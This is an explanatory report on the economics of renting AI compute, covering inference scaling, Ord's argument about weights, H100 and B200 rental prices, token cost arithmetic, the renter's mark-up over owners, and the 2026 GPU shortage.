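# Renting AI compute: can small actors buy the inference that large owners hold?

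## What does it mean to rent reasoning, and why might owning chips matter?

Renting AI compute means paying to use someone else's chips to train or run an AI model. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the hours of their use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of these hyperscalers (the largest general cloud companies) rent some of their chips to outside customers. So do neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips.

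Owning chips on this scale used to matter mainly for building models. It now matters for running them too, because a model can answer hard questions better with more compute to reason. A small actor, meaning a person, research group or small firm with few or no AI chips, may or may not be able to buy the same reasoning from chip owners.

### Training, inference and inference scaling

A language model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that developers set during training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, across trillions of tokens, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Post-training follows, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software reinforces whatever led to right answers. Inference means running the finished model. When someone sends a question,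 chips use the weights to compute a reply, one token at a time.

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every customer who uses the model. But inference adds a cost to every query, as *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, and a reply ten times as long takes roughly ten times the compute.

Inference scaling means spending more of that compute on each question to get a better answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sorts the methods by how they use the extra compute. Some lengthen a single chain of reasoning. Others generate several finished answers, then use a vote or a checker to pick one. Search methods score unfinished answers and extend only the promising ones.

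Using more tokens at inference improves scores a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 were given far bigger token budgets than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points, give or take 11, on only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many disciplines, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Scores rose by just 0.3 points on software engineering tasks, where an already large budget nearly doubled, and by the same amount on clinical questions, where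 the budget was about 600 times the usual one. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. An attempt counted as solved if any answer submitted along the way was right, so the results overstate the benefit of big budgets wherever nobody can check the answer.

### Ord's argument about weights

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, worked out what this means for whoever holds a model's weights.

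When capability came from training, someone who stole a model's weights, or downloaded an open-weight model (one that anyone may copy and run), got the expensive part for free and could then run it fairly cheaply. Ord considers what would change if pre-training stayed at about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, while the inference behind each answer grew a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the price of training a GPT-4-level model, which on Ord's figures was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for the extra inference on every answer, and at anything like the scale on which leading companies serve their models, that would cost much more than the training the thief avoided. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model would also get the pre-training for free but have to pay for the inference that provides the added capability.

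So weights lose value relative to the compute that runs them. In an October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) softened this claim, writing that the value of securing weights falls "somewhat". His main point was that "it matters less who has the model weights and more who obtains inference compute". He also added an exception for a thief who wants a few hard answers and doesn't plan to serve the model to millions. The inference bill is small for such a thief, and inference scaling lifts more models to the level the thief needs.

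The Forethought essay also gives a rule of thumb for converting one kind of compute into the other:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of magnitude of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of magnitude of inference}$$

The formula measures compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) counts as 24. If the model runs with 10,000 times its usual inference, which is four orders of magnitude more, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It should then perform like a model trained with about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and run with the usual amount of inference. Ord rounds this to $10^{27}$. A hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude more training compute, or about 25 times as much.

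These numbers date from early 2025, and the 0.7 was a midpoint: the studies Ord drew on supported values from 0.5 to 1. In the October revision he dropped the formula and kept only the range, adding that gains often flatten after a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the exchange rate against newer data. On a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training compute reached in 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls that gap 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would make the coefficient almost exactly 0.7. But the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or nearly 1.2 orders of magnitude, which implies a coefficient of roughly 0.86. Either figure fits the old range. A bigger problem for Ord's example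 is that scores stopped rising past some number of tokens in every release period Ruiloba Portilla examined, so a jump from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ through longer reasoning alone looks optimistic.

The argument also depends on how much of recent progress comes from longer thinking. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he took to be its base. He attributed between 63% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks to longer reasoning, and the rest to the model being better at the same reasoning length. His estimate covers only one pair of models, both now old. Rising token use can also overstate the role of longer thinking, because some of it only reflects larger tasks, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. A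 model uses more tokens on a week's work than on an hour's, but a person would also take longer, so the model's cost relative to human labour need not rise. The cost of any fixed level of capability also falls quickly, very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Both replies make inference look less like a permanent burden, but they do little to weaken the argument about ownership. On tasks where scores keep rising with the budget, whoever can spend more today still gets better results.

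### The case for renting

This seems to favour compute holders, the companies that own or control large stocks of AI chips. The objection is that anyone who lacks chips can rent them. Ord himself wrote of who *obtains* inference compute, and renting is one way to obtain it.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which reports that two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. By Epoch's median estimate, OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That was perhaps slightly more than Google DeepMind had, even though DeepMind's parent company owns an enormous number of chips.

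So a company can work at the frontier without owning the chips. But OpenAI's example is weak evidence about small actors, because OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a customer that large can negotiate terms that no provider offers to an unknown customer paying by credit card.

### Three things on sale

What a renter gets depends a good deal on which of three products they buy.

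Most people buy tokens from a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. Buyers send text to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner and pay by the token. They get access to the strongest models on sale and more control over inference than one might expect. Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Buyers can also add their own inference scaling. McFadyen and colleagues relied on large token budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work when the model's memory filled up, and repeated submissions, none of which requires access to the weights.

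But buyers of closed tokens cannot see what the extra money bought. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning effort a credence good, economists' term for a service, such as a car repair, whose value the customer cannot judge even after receiving it. Providers charge for reasoning tokens that customers cannot read. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. More effort does not reliably improve results, either. When the researchers moved OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol from "high" to "extra high" on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each task only once per setting, so some of that change is noise. Starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a check showed that the model had failed did at least as well as always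 paying for the top setting. The paper argues that reasoning charges should be verifiable. Several of the researchers work at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models.

The next layer, which Together AI sells, is tokens from a hosted open-weight model. The buyer still pays by the token and doesn't manage any chips, but chooses among models whose weights are public. If one host raises its prices, drops a model or turns the customer away, another host can serve the identical model. Buyers of a closed model don't have this option, because its developer decides who may sell it. But open-weight models are less capable. They have trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January 2026 on the general index in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and by six to seven months in hacking ability according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

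The last product is the bare chip, which providers sell by the GPU-hour (one AI chip for one hour). The buyer installs the model and controls how it runs. They can retrain it, keep the weights and the questions under their own control, and read all of its reasoning. They can also use search methods that score unfinished answers, which are awkward to run through someone else's interface. But they need engineers, and they pay for hours when the chips sit idle. They also need weights to install, which for a small actor means open ones. Someone who rents a thousand chips has enough hardware to run a leading closed model but cannot run it without the weights.

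A large AI developer has both the best model and full control over it. A small actor has to choose between the two, because it can only buy tokens from the best models and needs open weights for full control.

### Depth and volume

Chips can make their owner powerful through depth and volume, which differ greatly in cost. Depth is the amount of thinking that goes into one problem. A renter matches an owner in depth if they can give a single problem as much useful thought as the owner could. Volume is the number of problems that get that much thought at the same time.

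Ord's appendix to the Forethought essay has the arithmetic. Leaving out constant factors, the total compute that a model uses over its lifetime is about

$$C \approx ND + C_{\text{post-training}} + dNI$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens in the training data, $d$ the number of questions that users ask and $I$ the number of tokens per answer. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord takes $N = 10^{12}$, $D = 10^{13}$ and $I = 10^{3}$. Pre-training then costs $10^{25}$ units and one ordinary answer costs $10^{15}$, so it takes ten billion ordinary answers to equal the pre-training run.

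Increasing a single answer from a thousand tokens to 100 million, the largest budget that McFadyen and colleagues allowed on any task, brings its compute to $10^{20}$ units, still only a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training compute. Making all ten billion answers just 100 times longer would take as much compute as a hundred pre-training runs. Anyone can therefore scale up one question, but only someone with a great many chips can scale up every question. This limit is unavoidable because twice the output takes twice as many copies of the model, and so twice the inference compute.

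A small renter therefore has the best chance of competing with an owner on depth, especially where performance plateaus. If a model stops improving after 5 million tokens, an owner gains nothing from being able to spend 5 billion on the same problem. Where performance is still rising, the owner keeps an edge, but extending it costs more and more. The FrontierMath result suggests that spending ten times as much adds about 12 points, while on Humanity's Last Exam it adds around 6.

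The best way for a renter to buy deeper reasoning has also changed. Splitting a fixed budget across ten separate attempts used to work well, but McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefit less from this, and three of the most recent did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one long run. A long run needs steady access to a model throughout, so a short burst of cheap capacity is a poor substitute.

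### Three buyers and four tests

Three imaginary buyers show how much renters' budgets and needs differ. A person with $10,000 wants deep reasoning on perhaps one hard problem. A firm with $1 million a year wants good answers to a steady stream of questions. A lab that owns no chips and spends $1 billion a month renting them wants both deep reasoning and a large volume of answers. The lab spends the equivalent of the person's whole budget in about 26 seconds and the firm's annual budget in about 43 minutes. Even this lab would not be the largest tenant. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, more than three times the lab's rate.

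For any of these buyers, renting can stand in for owning only if it passes four tests.

- Price. The buyer has to be able to afford the depth or volume that an owner would use, with the provider's margin on top.
- Availability. There has to be something to rent. Money is little help when other customers hold every chip, or when a provider's rate limit caps how much anyone may use a model in an hour.
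- Permission. A provider may turn away a buyer who can pay, because of who they are or what they want to ask, and the law may require it to.
- Durability. Access has to last as long as the need for it. Contracts run out, providers withdraw models, and an owner who can earn more by using its chips itself, and by putting those profits into still more chips, may stop renting them out just when they have become most valuable.

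## What does rented reasoning cost?

Providers rent chips by the GPU-hour, and Nvidia's H100 is close to a standard chip. Nvidia released it in 2022 and has since added the H200, which has more memory, and the much faster B200 and B300, but the H100 still has the longest price history. In late 2026, a neocloud charges around $3 an hour for an H100, and a hyperscaler's list price can be four times that.

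But a buyer of reasoning wants tokens, and the number of tokens an H100 produces in an hour depends heavily on how busy the chip is. The cost per token therefore depends on both the hourly price and how fully the chip is used.

### H100 prices since 2023

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes one of the longest series of GPU rental prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices across the market, in which hyperscalers count for more than neoclouds and marketplaces. The same page gives one-year contract prices as the range covering the middle half of the market.

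| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | none | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
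| April 2026 | none | $2.10–2.70 |

Both columns fall until late 2025 and then diverge. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite hardly moved, while the midpoint of the contract range rose 38%. Some of this is probably because the composite weights hyperscalers heavily, and SemiAnalysis also blends in new survey prices gradually. Anyone watching only the composite would have missed the 2026 price rise, even though on-demand H100s had sold out by February.

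Prices later in 2026 come from other indices. Ornn, which runs a trading platform for AI compute, put the H100's rental price at $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. During those thirty days the price moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3. By mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74. The latest figure is $2.95 for 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). So a four-year-old chip rents for about what the composite showed in mid-2025, and well over what a one-year contract cost then.

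### Why price measures disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for the same week, which is 29% higher. The advertised median counts each of 36 listings equally, whether or not anybody rented at that price. The transaction index covers only neoclouds and gives more weight to larger rentals, and larger customers tend to negotiate. Someone who rents one machine by credit card will probably pay closer to $3.53.

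EconoTimes doesn't name the publisher of either measure. The transaction index sounds like Ornn's, which the company describes as "grounded in actual market transactions" in BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*. If it is Ornn's, the price must have dropped by a fifth between 7 and 16 September, since the October report puts the index 4.6% above its level thirty days before. A drop that fast is possible in this market, but two different indices would explain the numbers just as well. The transaction index can't be the one in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method for an index meant to underpin financial contracts, because that method uses posted on-demand prices. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page also lists an H100 index, with neocloud and hyperscaler tiers.

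The type of provider affects the price far more than the choice of index. Keenable's *Published H100 rates span $1.80 to $12.29 per GPU-hour* (2026), a machine-compiled survey of 18 providers at the end of August, found that specialist clouds and marketplaces mostly charged between $1.80 and $3.90, while hyperscaler list prices were between $10.34 and $12.29. Prices can also vary within one hyperscaler. Microsoft's Azure charges $12.29 per GPU-hour on a machine with eight H100s, but $6.98 on a machine with two H100s of a different variant.

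Some of that gap pays for better equipment and service. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) grades the market by the quality of the network, host machine and support, and in April 2026 it put the H100 at $6.52, $3.59 or $2.69 depending on the grade. Training models across hundreds of chips requires the expensive network, but running one open-weight model on one machine mostly doesn't, so a small actor can avoid the hyperscaler premium unless their employer or their data ties them to a particular cloud.

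The price also depends on the length of the commitment. IntuitionLabs puts the spot price of Azure's eight-chip machine at $18.17 an hour, against $98.32 on demand, an 82% discount in return for letting Azure take the machine back at short notice. (Price indices also use "spot" to mean today's market price.) For longer commitments, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, puts a one-year H100 contract at 86% of the one-month price and a five-year contract at 60%. These are estimates by Ornn's analysts, and sellers don't have to offer those prices.

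### B200 and B300 prices

Rental prices for the newest chips have risen much faster. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the B200 cost $2.31 an hour on Ornn's index in early March 2026 and $4.95 six weeks later. The price had reached $6.75 by 7 September. EconoTimes gives $9.52 for the B200 on 28 November and $10.85 for the B300.

That would be a fourfold rise for the B200 in nine months. But the November figures need some caution, because EconoTimes calls them "implied" prices without explaining how anyone derived them. The H200 also rose, from $4.56 on Ornn's index in September to $6.88 in the November figures, so some of the autumn jump may come from switching measures. A range of $7 to $10 for a B200 seems safer than either number alone.

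### From hours to tokens

The conversion takes one line:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{hourly price} \times \text{chips}}{\text{millions of tokens per hour} \times \text{share of time in use}}$$

Renting eight H100s at $2.74 each per hour costs $21.92 an hour. If the machine produces 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour, a million tokens cost $1.22. If it is busy only half the time, a million tokens cost $2.44.

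The 5,000 is only an illustration, and measured speeds for recent models are higher. SemiAnalysis tested MiniMax M2.5/M2.7, an open-weight model with 230 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up 230 of the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s. Each chip processed 1,891 tokens a second while every user received 44 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. At that rate, eight chips process about 54 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.40 if the machine is fully used and $0.80 if it is half idle.

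That $0.40 averages the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes. SemiAnalysis used requests with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, so only one token in nine was output. Dividing the whole rental cost by the output tokens alone gives $3.62 per million. Reasoning consists mostly of writing, which takes more chip time per token than reading, so for replies of similar length, a million reasoning tokens cost between $0.40 and $3.62. Ornn calculated that a smaller open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, costs $0.27 per million output tokens on a fully used H100 and $0.64 under more realistic conditions.

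More expensive chips can produce cheaper tokens. In the SemiAnalysis tests, a B200 ran MiniMax about five times as fast as an H100. At the late November rents, a million tokens cost $0.28 on the B200 and $0.43 on the H100. When each user got 66 tokens a second, the gap was narrower, with a million tokens costing $0.56 on the B200 and $0.65 on the H100.

The H100 also can't hold the largest open-weight models. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* dashboard lists GLM 5.3 at 744 billion weights and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion, and notes that the H100's generation "struggles to serve K3 at all". A renter who wants a model of that size needs something like eight B300s, which cost $87 an hour at the November price.

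### Hosted tokens and closed models

A buyer who doesn't want to manage a machine can buy tokens from a host. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a post by the small hosting company Umans, gives a price of $0.14 per million input tokens for the open-weight model of that name. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5.5, a closed model from earlier in 2026, is $5.00, about 36 times as much.

These prices can be compared using the workload from the MiniMax test, in which a model reads eight million tokens and writes one million. Rented H100s running MiniMax handle this workload for $3.62 if the machine is full. The hosted DeepSeek model costs $1.12 for the reading, plus a charge for output. GPT-5.5 costs $40 for the reading alone, though discounts for repeated text would lower that. Output from closed models is also expensive. At June 2026 list prices, a million output tokens cost $12 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and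 $15 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strongest models have changed since then, and their prices may be higher.

Price per token is a poor guide when one model needs more tokens than another to finish the same job. Ornn therefore compared the cost of completing a task among models with similar scores on a general index. The cheapest suitable open-weight model cost about a fifth as much as a comparable closed one. This advantage did not hold at every score, and no open model scored high enough to compare at the top of the range. Ornn has a financial interest in open models because it earns its money from chip rental markets, which benefit when people run them, but the fivefold difference it found is modest compared with the gap in list prices.

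Providers also charge different prices for the same open model. In snapshots that Ornn cites, several popular models each had eighteen to twenty-two providers, and the most expensive charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. Some providers compress the weights more or run less reliable services, so the cheapest offer isn't always equivalent to the others.

### Why sharing a machine makes tokens cheaper

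To generate one token, a chip has to fetch the model's active weights from memory and do some arithmetic with them. The fetching takes longer, so the arithmetic units are nearly idle when the chip serves a single user. A chip serving fifty users can fetch weights once and use them for the next token of many replies, so most of the extra output adds almost nothing to the cost until the arithmetic units are fully used or the memory is full.

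*Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) measured how the number of requests running at once affects cost, using a set of 2,993 medical requests. Two chips took 2,034 seconds to process the set with eight requests running at once and 774 seconds with 48, which cut the cost by 62%. Running more than 48 at once made users wait longer with little further gain.

A low rate of requests is even more costly. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran three open-weight models on Azure's H100s and varied how often requests arrived. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* reports these costs per million output tokens:

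| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0 |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.2 |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.0 |

The cheapest row isn't really usable for a chat product, because the typical user waited more than two seconds for the first word. At 25 requests a second, the model answered promptly and the cost was only 18% above the floor. Patil turned off the features that let a server reuse repeated text, so real services should do somewhat better. The models are small and old by late-2026 standards, but the shape of the curve should carry over to larger ones because it comes mostly from paying for an underused chip. At one request a second, Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million tokens, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far better model.

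A firm with steady traffic can therefore get close to the cheap end on its own machine. A person working on one problem can't, unless they keep the machine busy by running many attempts in parallel. But newer models gain less from separate attempts, and a single long run uses a private machine very inefficiently. If a lone user of eight H100s got 89 tokens a second, about the fastest per-user speed in the MiniMax tests, a million output tokens would cost $68. The model would run faster with nobody else on the machine, but it would have to write about 400 tokens a second to match the $15 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs for the same number of tokens. A single session also leaves most of a machine's capacity unused. On Umans's service, one session writes around 600 tokens a second, while a full machine sustains 95,000.

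People still rent private machines for other reasons. *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes an astronomy group that ran a 27-billion-weight model on dedicated H100s because its members wanted to keep unpublished work away from commercial services. The group rejected many larger models because they didn't fit in memory or answered too slowly. It paid more per token for privacy and control, and gave up some capability.

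### Charging for use instead of time

A server rented by the hour costs the same whether it serves one user or runs at capacity. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, propose charging for the resources a workload consumes instead. They ran eight models on a machine with eight B200 GPUs and found that workloads that would have been billed at the same hourly rate differed by up to 45 times in their use of a single resource.

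Their system meters three resources: arithmetic, memory bandwidth and traffic between chips. With their settings, the bill as a share of the flat hourly price is

$$\text{bill share} = 0.25 + 0.25 \sum_{r=1}^{3} \frac{u_r}{\bar{u}_r}$$

where $u_r$ is the customer's use of a resource and $\bar{u}_r$ the average use across the provider's customers. An average customer pays exactly the old price. A cap stops any bill from exceeding 1.5 times that price, and the fixed 0.25 pays for occupying the machine at all.

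This would help a small actor less than it might seem to. Even a customer who used nothing would pay a quarter of the flat rate, so the price could fall at most fourfold, whereas Patil measured a 24-fold difference. A lone user running a reasoning model also uses a lot of memory bandwidth. If they used twice the average bandwidth and almost none of the other two resources, they would pay 75% of the flat rate.

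Providers don't have an obvious reason to adopt the scheme, either. If no new customers arrive, the provider loses money because bills are capped. In simulations by McDougall and colleagues, the scheme raised revenue in 86% of cases where a provider served 15–30% of its possible market, but in only 10% of cases where it served more than 60%. So it would suit a small provider trying to win light users from a larger rival. Charging by the token is a cruder version of the same idea, and a lone reasoner gains more from it because other users use the rest of the machine's capacity.

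### What owners pay, and the renter's mark-up

Zhuang and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of owning a chip, per hour of useful work:

$$\text{cost per useful hour} = \frac{1}{u}\left(\frac{P}{8760\,Y} + k \cdot \text{PUE} \cdot E + \frac{mP}{8760}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the purchase price, $Y$ the lifetime in years, $u$ the share of time in use, $k$ the power draw in kilowatts, $E$ the price of electricity per kilowatt-hour and $m$ yearly upkeep as a share of the purchase price. PUE is the ratio of a data centre's total power to the power that reaches the computers, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

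Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $324,438 for a new machine with eight H100s, or $40,555 per chip. Over five years of constant use, that comes to $0.93 per chip-hour. Power adds $0.17, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server, a PUE of 1.3 and electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Annual upkeep at 3% of the purchase price adds $0.14, for a total of $1.23. That is close to the $1.17 that SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* uses for a hyperscaler that owns its H100s.

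At $2.74 a renter pays about 2.3 times the large owner's cost. The mark-up is much bigger on newer chips, going by SemiAnalysis' July estimates of owners' costs and EconoTimes' November rents:

| Chip | Large owner's cost per hour | Rent per hour | Rent ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | $2.95 | 2.5 |
| H200 | $1.22 | $6.88 | 5.6 |
| B200 | $1.73 | $9.52 | 5.5 |
| B300 | $2.26 | $10.85 | 4.8 |

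With Ornn's September price of $6.75, the B200's ratio would be 3.9, still well above the H100's. Not all of this is profit. Providers also pay for sales staff, support and hours when nobody rents the chip, and they risk rents collapsing before they have earned back the purchase price. But at $10.85 an hour, a $68,035 B300 would earn back its purchase price in about 260 days of continuous rental. A provider that bought early and rents at today's prices is making a large profit.

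A mark-up of 5.5 means an owner gets 5.5 times as many tokens as a renter for the same money, or 0.74 orders of magnitude more. If both spent the same amount on each question and scores kept rising at the rates seen in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the owner would score roughly 9 points higher on FrontierMath and 4 or 5 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The renter's handicap is real but not overwhelming, and it disappears where more tokens no longer raise scores.

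Whether a small actor should buy chips depends mainly on how much of the time it would use them. Adding 10% interest on half the purchase price, the average amount outstanding, brings the cost of owning an H100 to about $1.47 an hour. An owner has to keep the chip busy 54% of the time to beat renting at $2.74 an hour for only the hours needed. The case for buying is stronger when the alternative is a year's rental contract, because the renter pays for idle hours too. Small buyers will also pay more than a hyperscaler for electricity, space and staff.

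People who need only small models can use cheaper hardware. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) is a guide for small businesses that includes tests of a $2,000 gaming card. It reports electricity costs of $0.001–0.005 per million tokens on some workloads, plus $0.01–0.05 for the hardware when its price is spread over two years. At 30 million tokens a day, the card would pay for itself within a week if the alternative were Claude Opus 4.5 at $15 per million. But that comparison is between a model small enough for a gaming card and one of the strongest closed models of its time. The card can sort documents cheaply, but it can't replace a stronger model for deep reasoning.

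### What each of the three buyers gets

The table below shows what the person, the firm and the lab can each buy at these prices. It assumes a closed model costs $15 per million tokens. For the open model, it assumes MiniMax runs at full load on eight-H100 machines rented at $2.74 per chip-hour, with the whole rental cost assigned to output tokens.

| | Person, $10,000 once | Firm, $1 million a year | Lab, $1 billion a month |
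|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model tokens | 667 million | 67 billion a year | 67 trillion a month |
| Answers of 5 million tokens each | 133 | 37 a day | 13 million a month |
| Runs of 100 million tokens each | 6 | 667 a year | 667,000 a month |
| Eight-H100 machines | One for 19 days | Five all year | 62,500 |
| Open-model output tokens | 2.8 billion | 276 billion a year | 276 trillion a month |

On a single problem, the person can match the deepest reasoning in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, if a provider will sell it to them. A run of 100 million tokens, the maximum in those tests, costs $1,500 even if the provider bills every token as output. If a newer flagship model cost four times as much, the person could still afford one such run and have money left.

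However, they may have to wait for it. At 44 tokens a second, a model needs 26 days to write 100 million tokens one after another. At the 600 tokens a second that Umans reports for a single session, it needs 46 hours. Faster output costs more because a chip that gives each user more tokens per second can serve fewer users. In the MiniMax tests on H100s, doubling the speed from 44 to 89 tokens a second raised the cost per token 2.3 times. The person has to choose which tasks to run fast, while a rich buyer can pay for speed on all of them.

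The firm can buy 37 answers a day at 5 million tokens each, which is plenty if only its hardest questions need that much thought, but too few to cover every customer query. The choice of product matters more for the firm than for the person, because the firm has enough steady work to keep machines busy. Switching suitable tasks from closed-model tokens to rented machines could give it about four times as much output for the same budget, or twice as much if the machines are half idle. Buying machines would provide more computing for the money in the long run. With $1 million, the firm could rent five eight-H100 machines for one year or buy three that could run for five years, but buying three would use up nearly all the money before the firm had paid for any electricity.

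The lab can rent about 500,000 H100s, a bit under a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It would probably pay less than $2.74 per hour for each H100, since customers of that size negotiate long contracts. It would also run its own model, so it wouldn't pay the closed-model price.

The mark-up hurts the lab most. An owner paying $1.17 per chip-hour could run nearly 1.2 million H100s on the lab's budget of $1 billion a month, about 670,000 more than the lab can rent. The person pays an even higher mark-up, but they need only one long run for one problem, and halving its price would save them $750.

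## Who gets capacity when there is not enough?

The prices above help only buyers who can find a seller, and for much of 2026 many could not. In mid-April a B200 rented for $4.95 an hour on Ornn's index. Around the start of that month, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's cloud. These were spot rentals, normally the cheap option. Hyperscalers charge more even without a shortage, but a buyer who had budgeted from the index would still have gotten far fewer chips than planned, or none.

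A posted on-demand price can be even more misleading, because it can stay on a provider's website for months while the provider has nothing to rent at that price.

### How the shortage developed

Until late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia shipped more of its newer Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. But demand for H100s held up because people were using more open-weight models and more inference overall. In January 2026, supply also tightened. Memory prices jumped, and contract prices for two common types were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped plans to install new chips.

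Demand then rose sharply. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than a chat, and image and video generators also increased demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion about three months later. Customers took most of the remaining chips in January and February. By March it was hard to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time, and by early April customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Someone who first needed a cluster in April faced a wait of four or five months, unless another customer gave one up.

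Prices kept rising through the summer. The neocloud Nebius raised its hourly price for an on-demand H100 from $2.95 in May to $4.50 on 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). The October increase alone was 17–21%, depending on the chip. Nebius's management also indicated that it could already sell all of its 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts, so demand still exceeded supply after several price rises in five months.

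*B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that B300 rents dropped 7% between the end of October and 24 November, after climbing steadily for a year. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for AI computing, which gave them to Bloomberg. On 19 November a US rule took effect that restricts data centres in several countries from serving Chinese customers with advanced American chips, and data centres across Asia began offering the capacity to American buyers. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Ornn's B300 price had been falling since mid-October. By the end of November it was down 24%.

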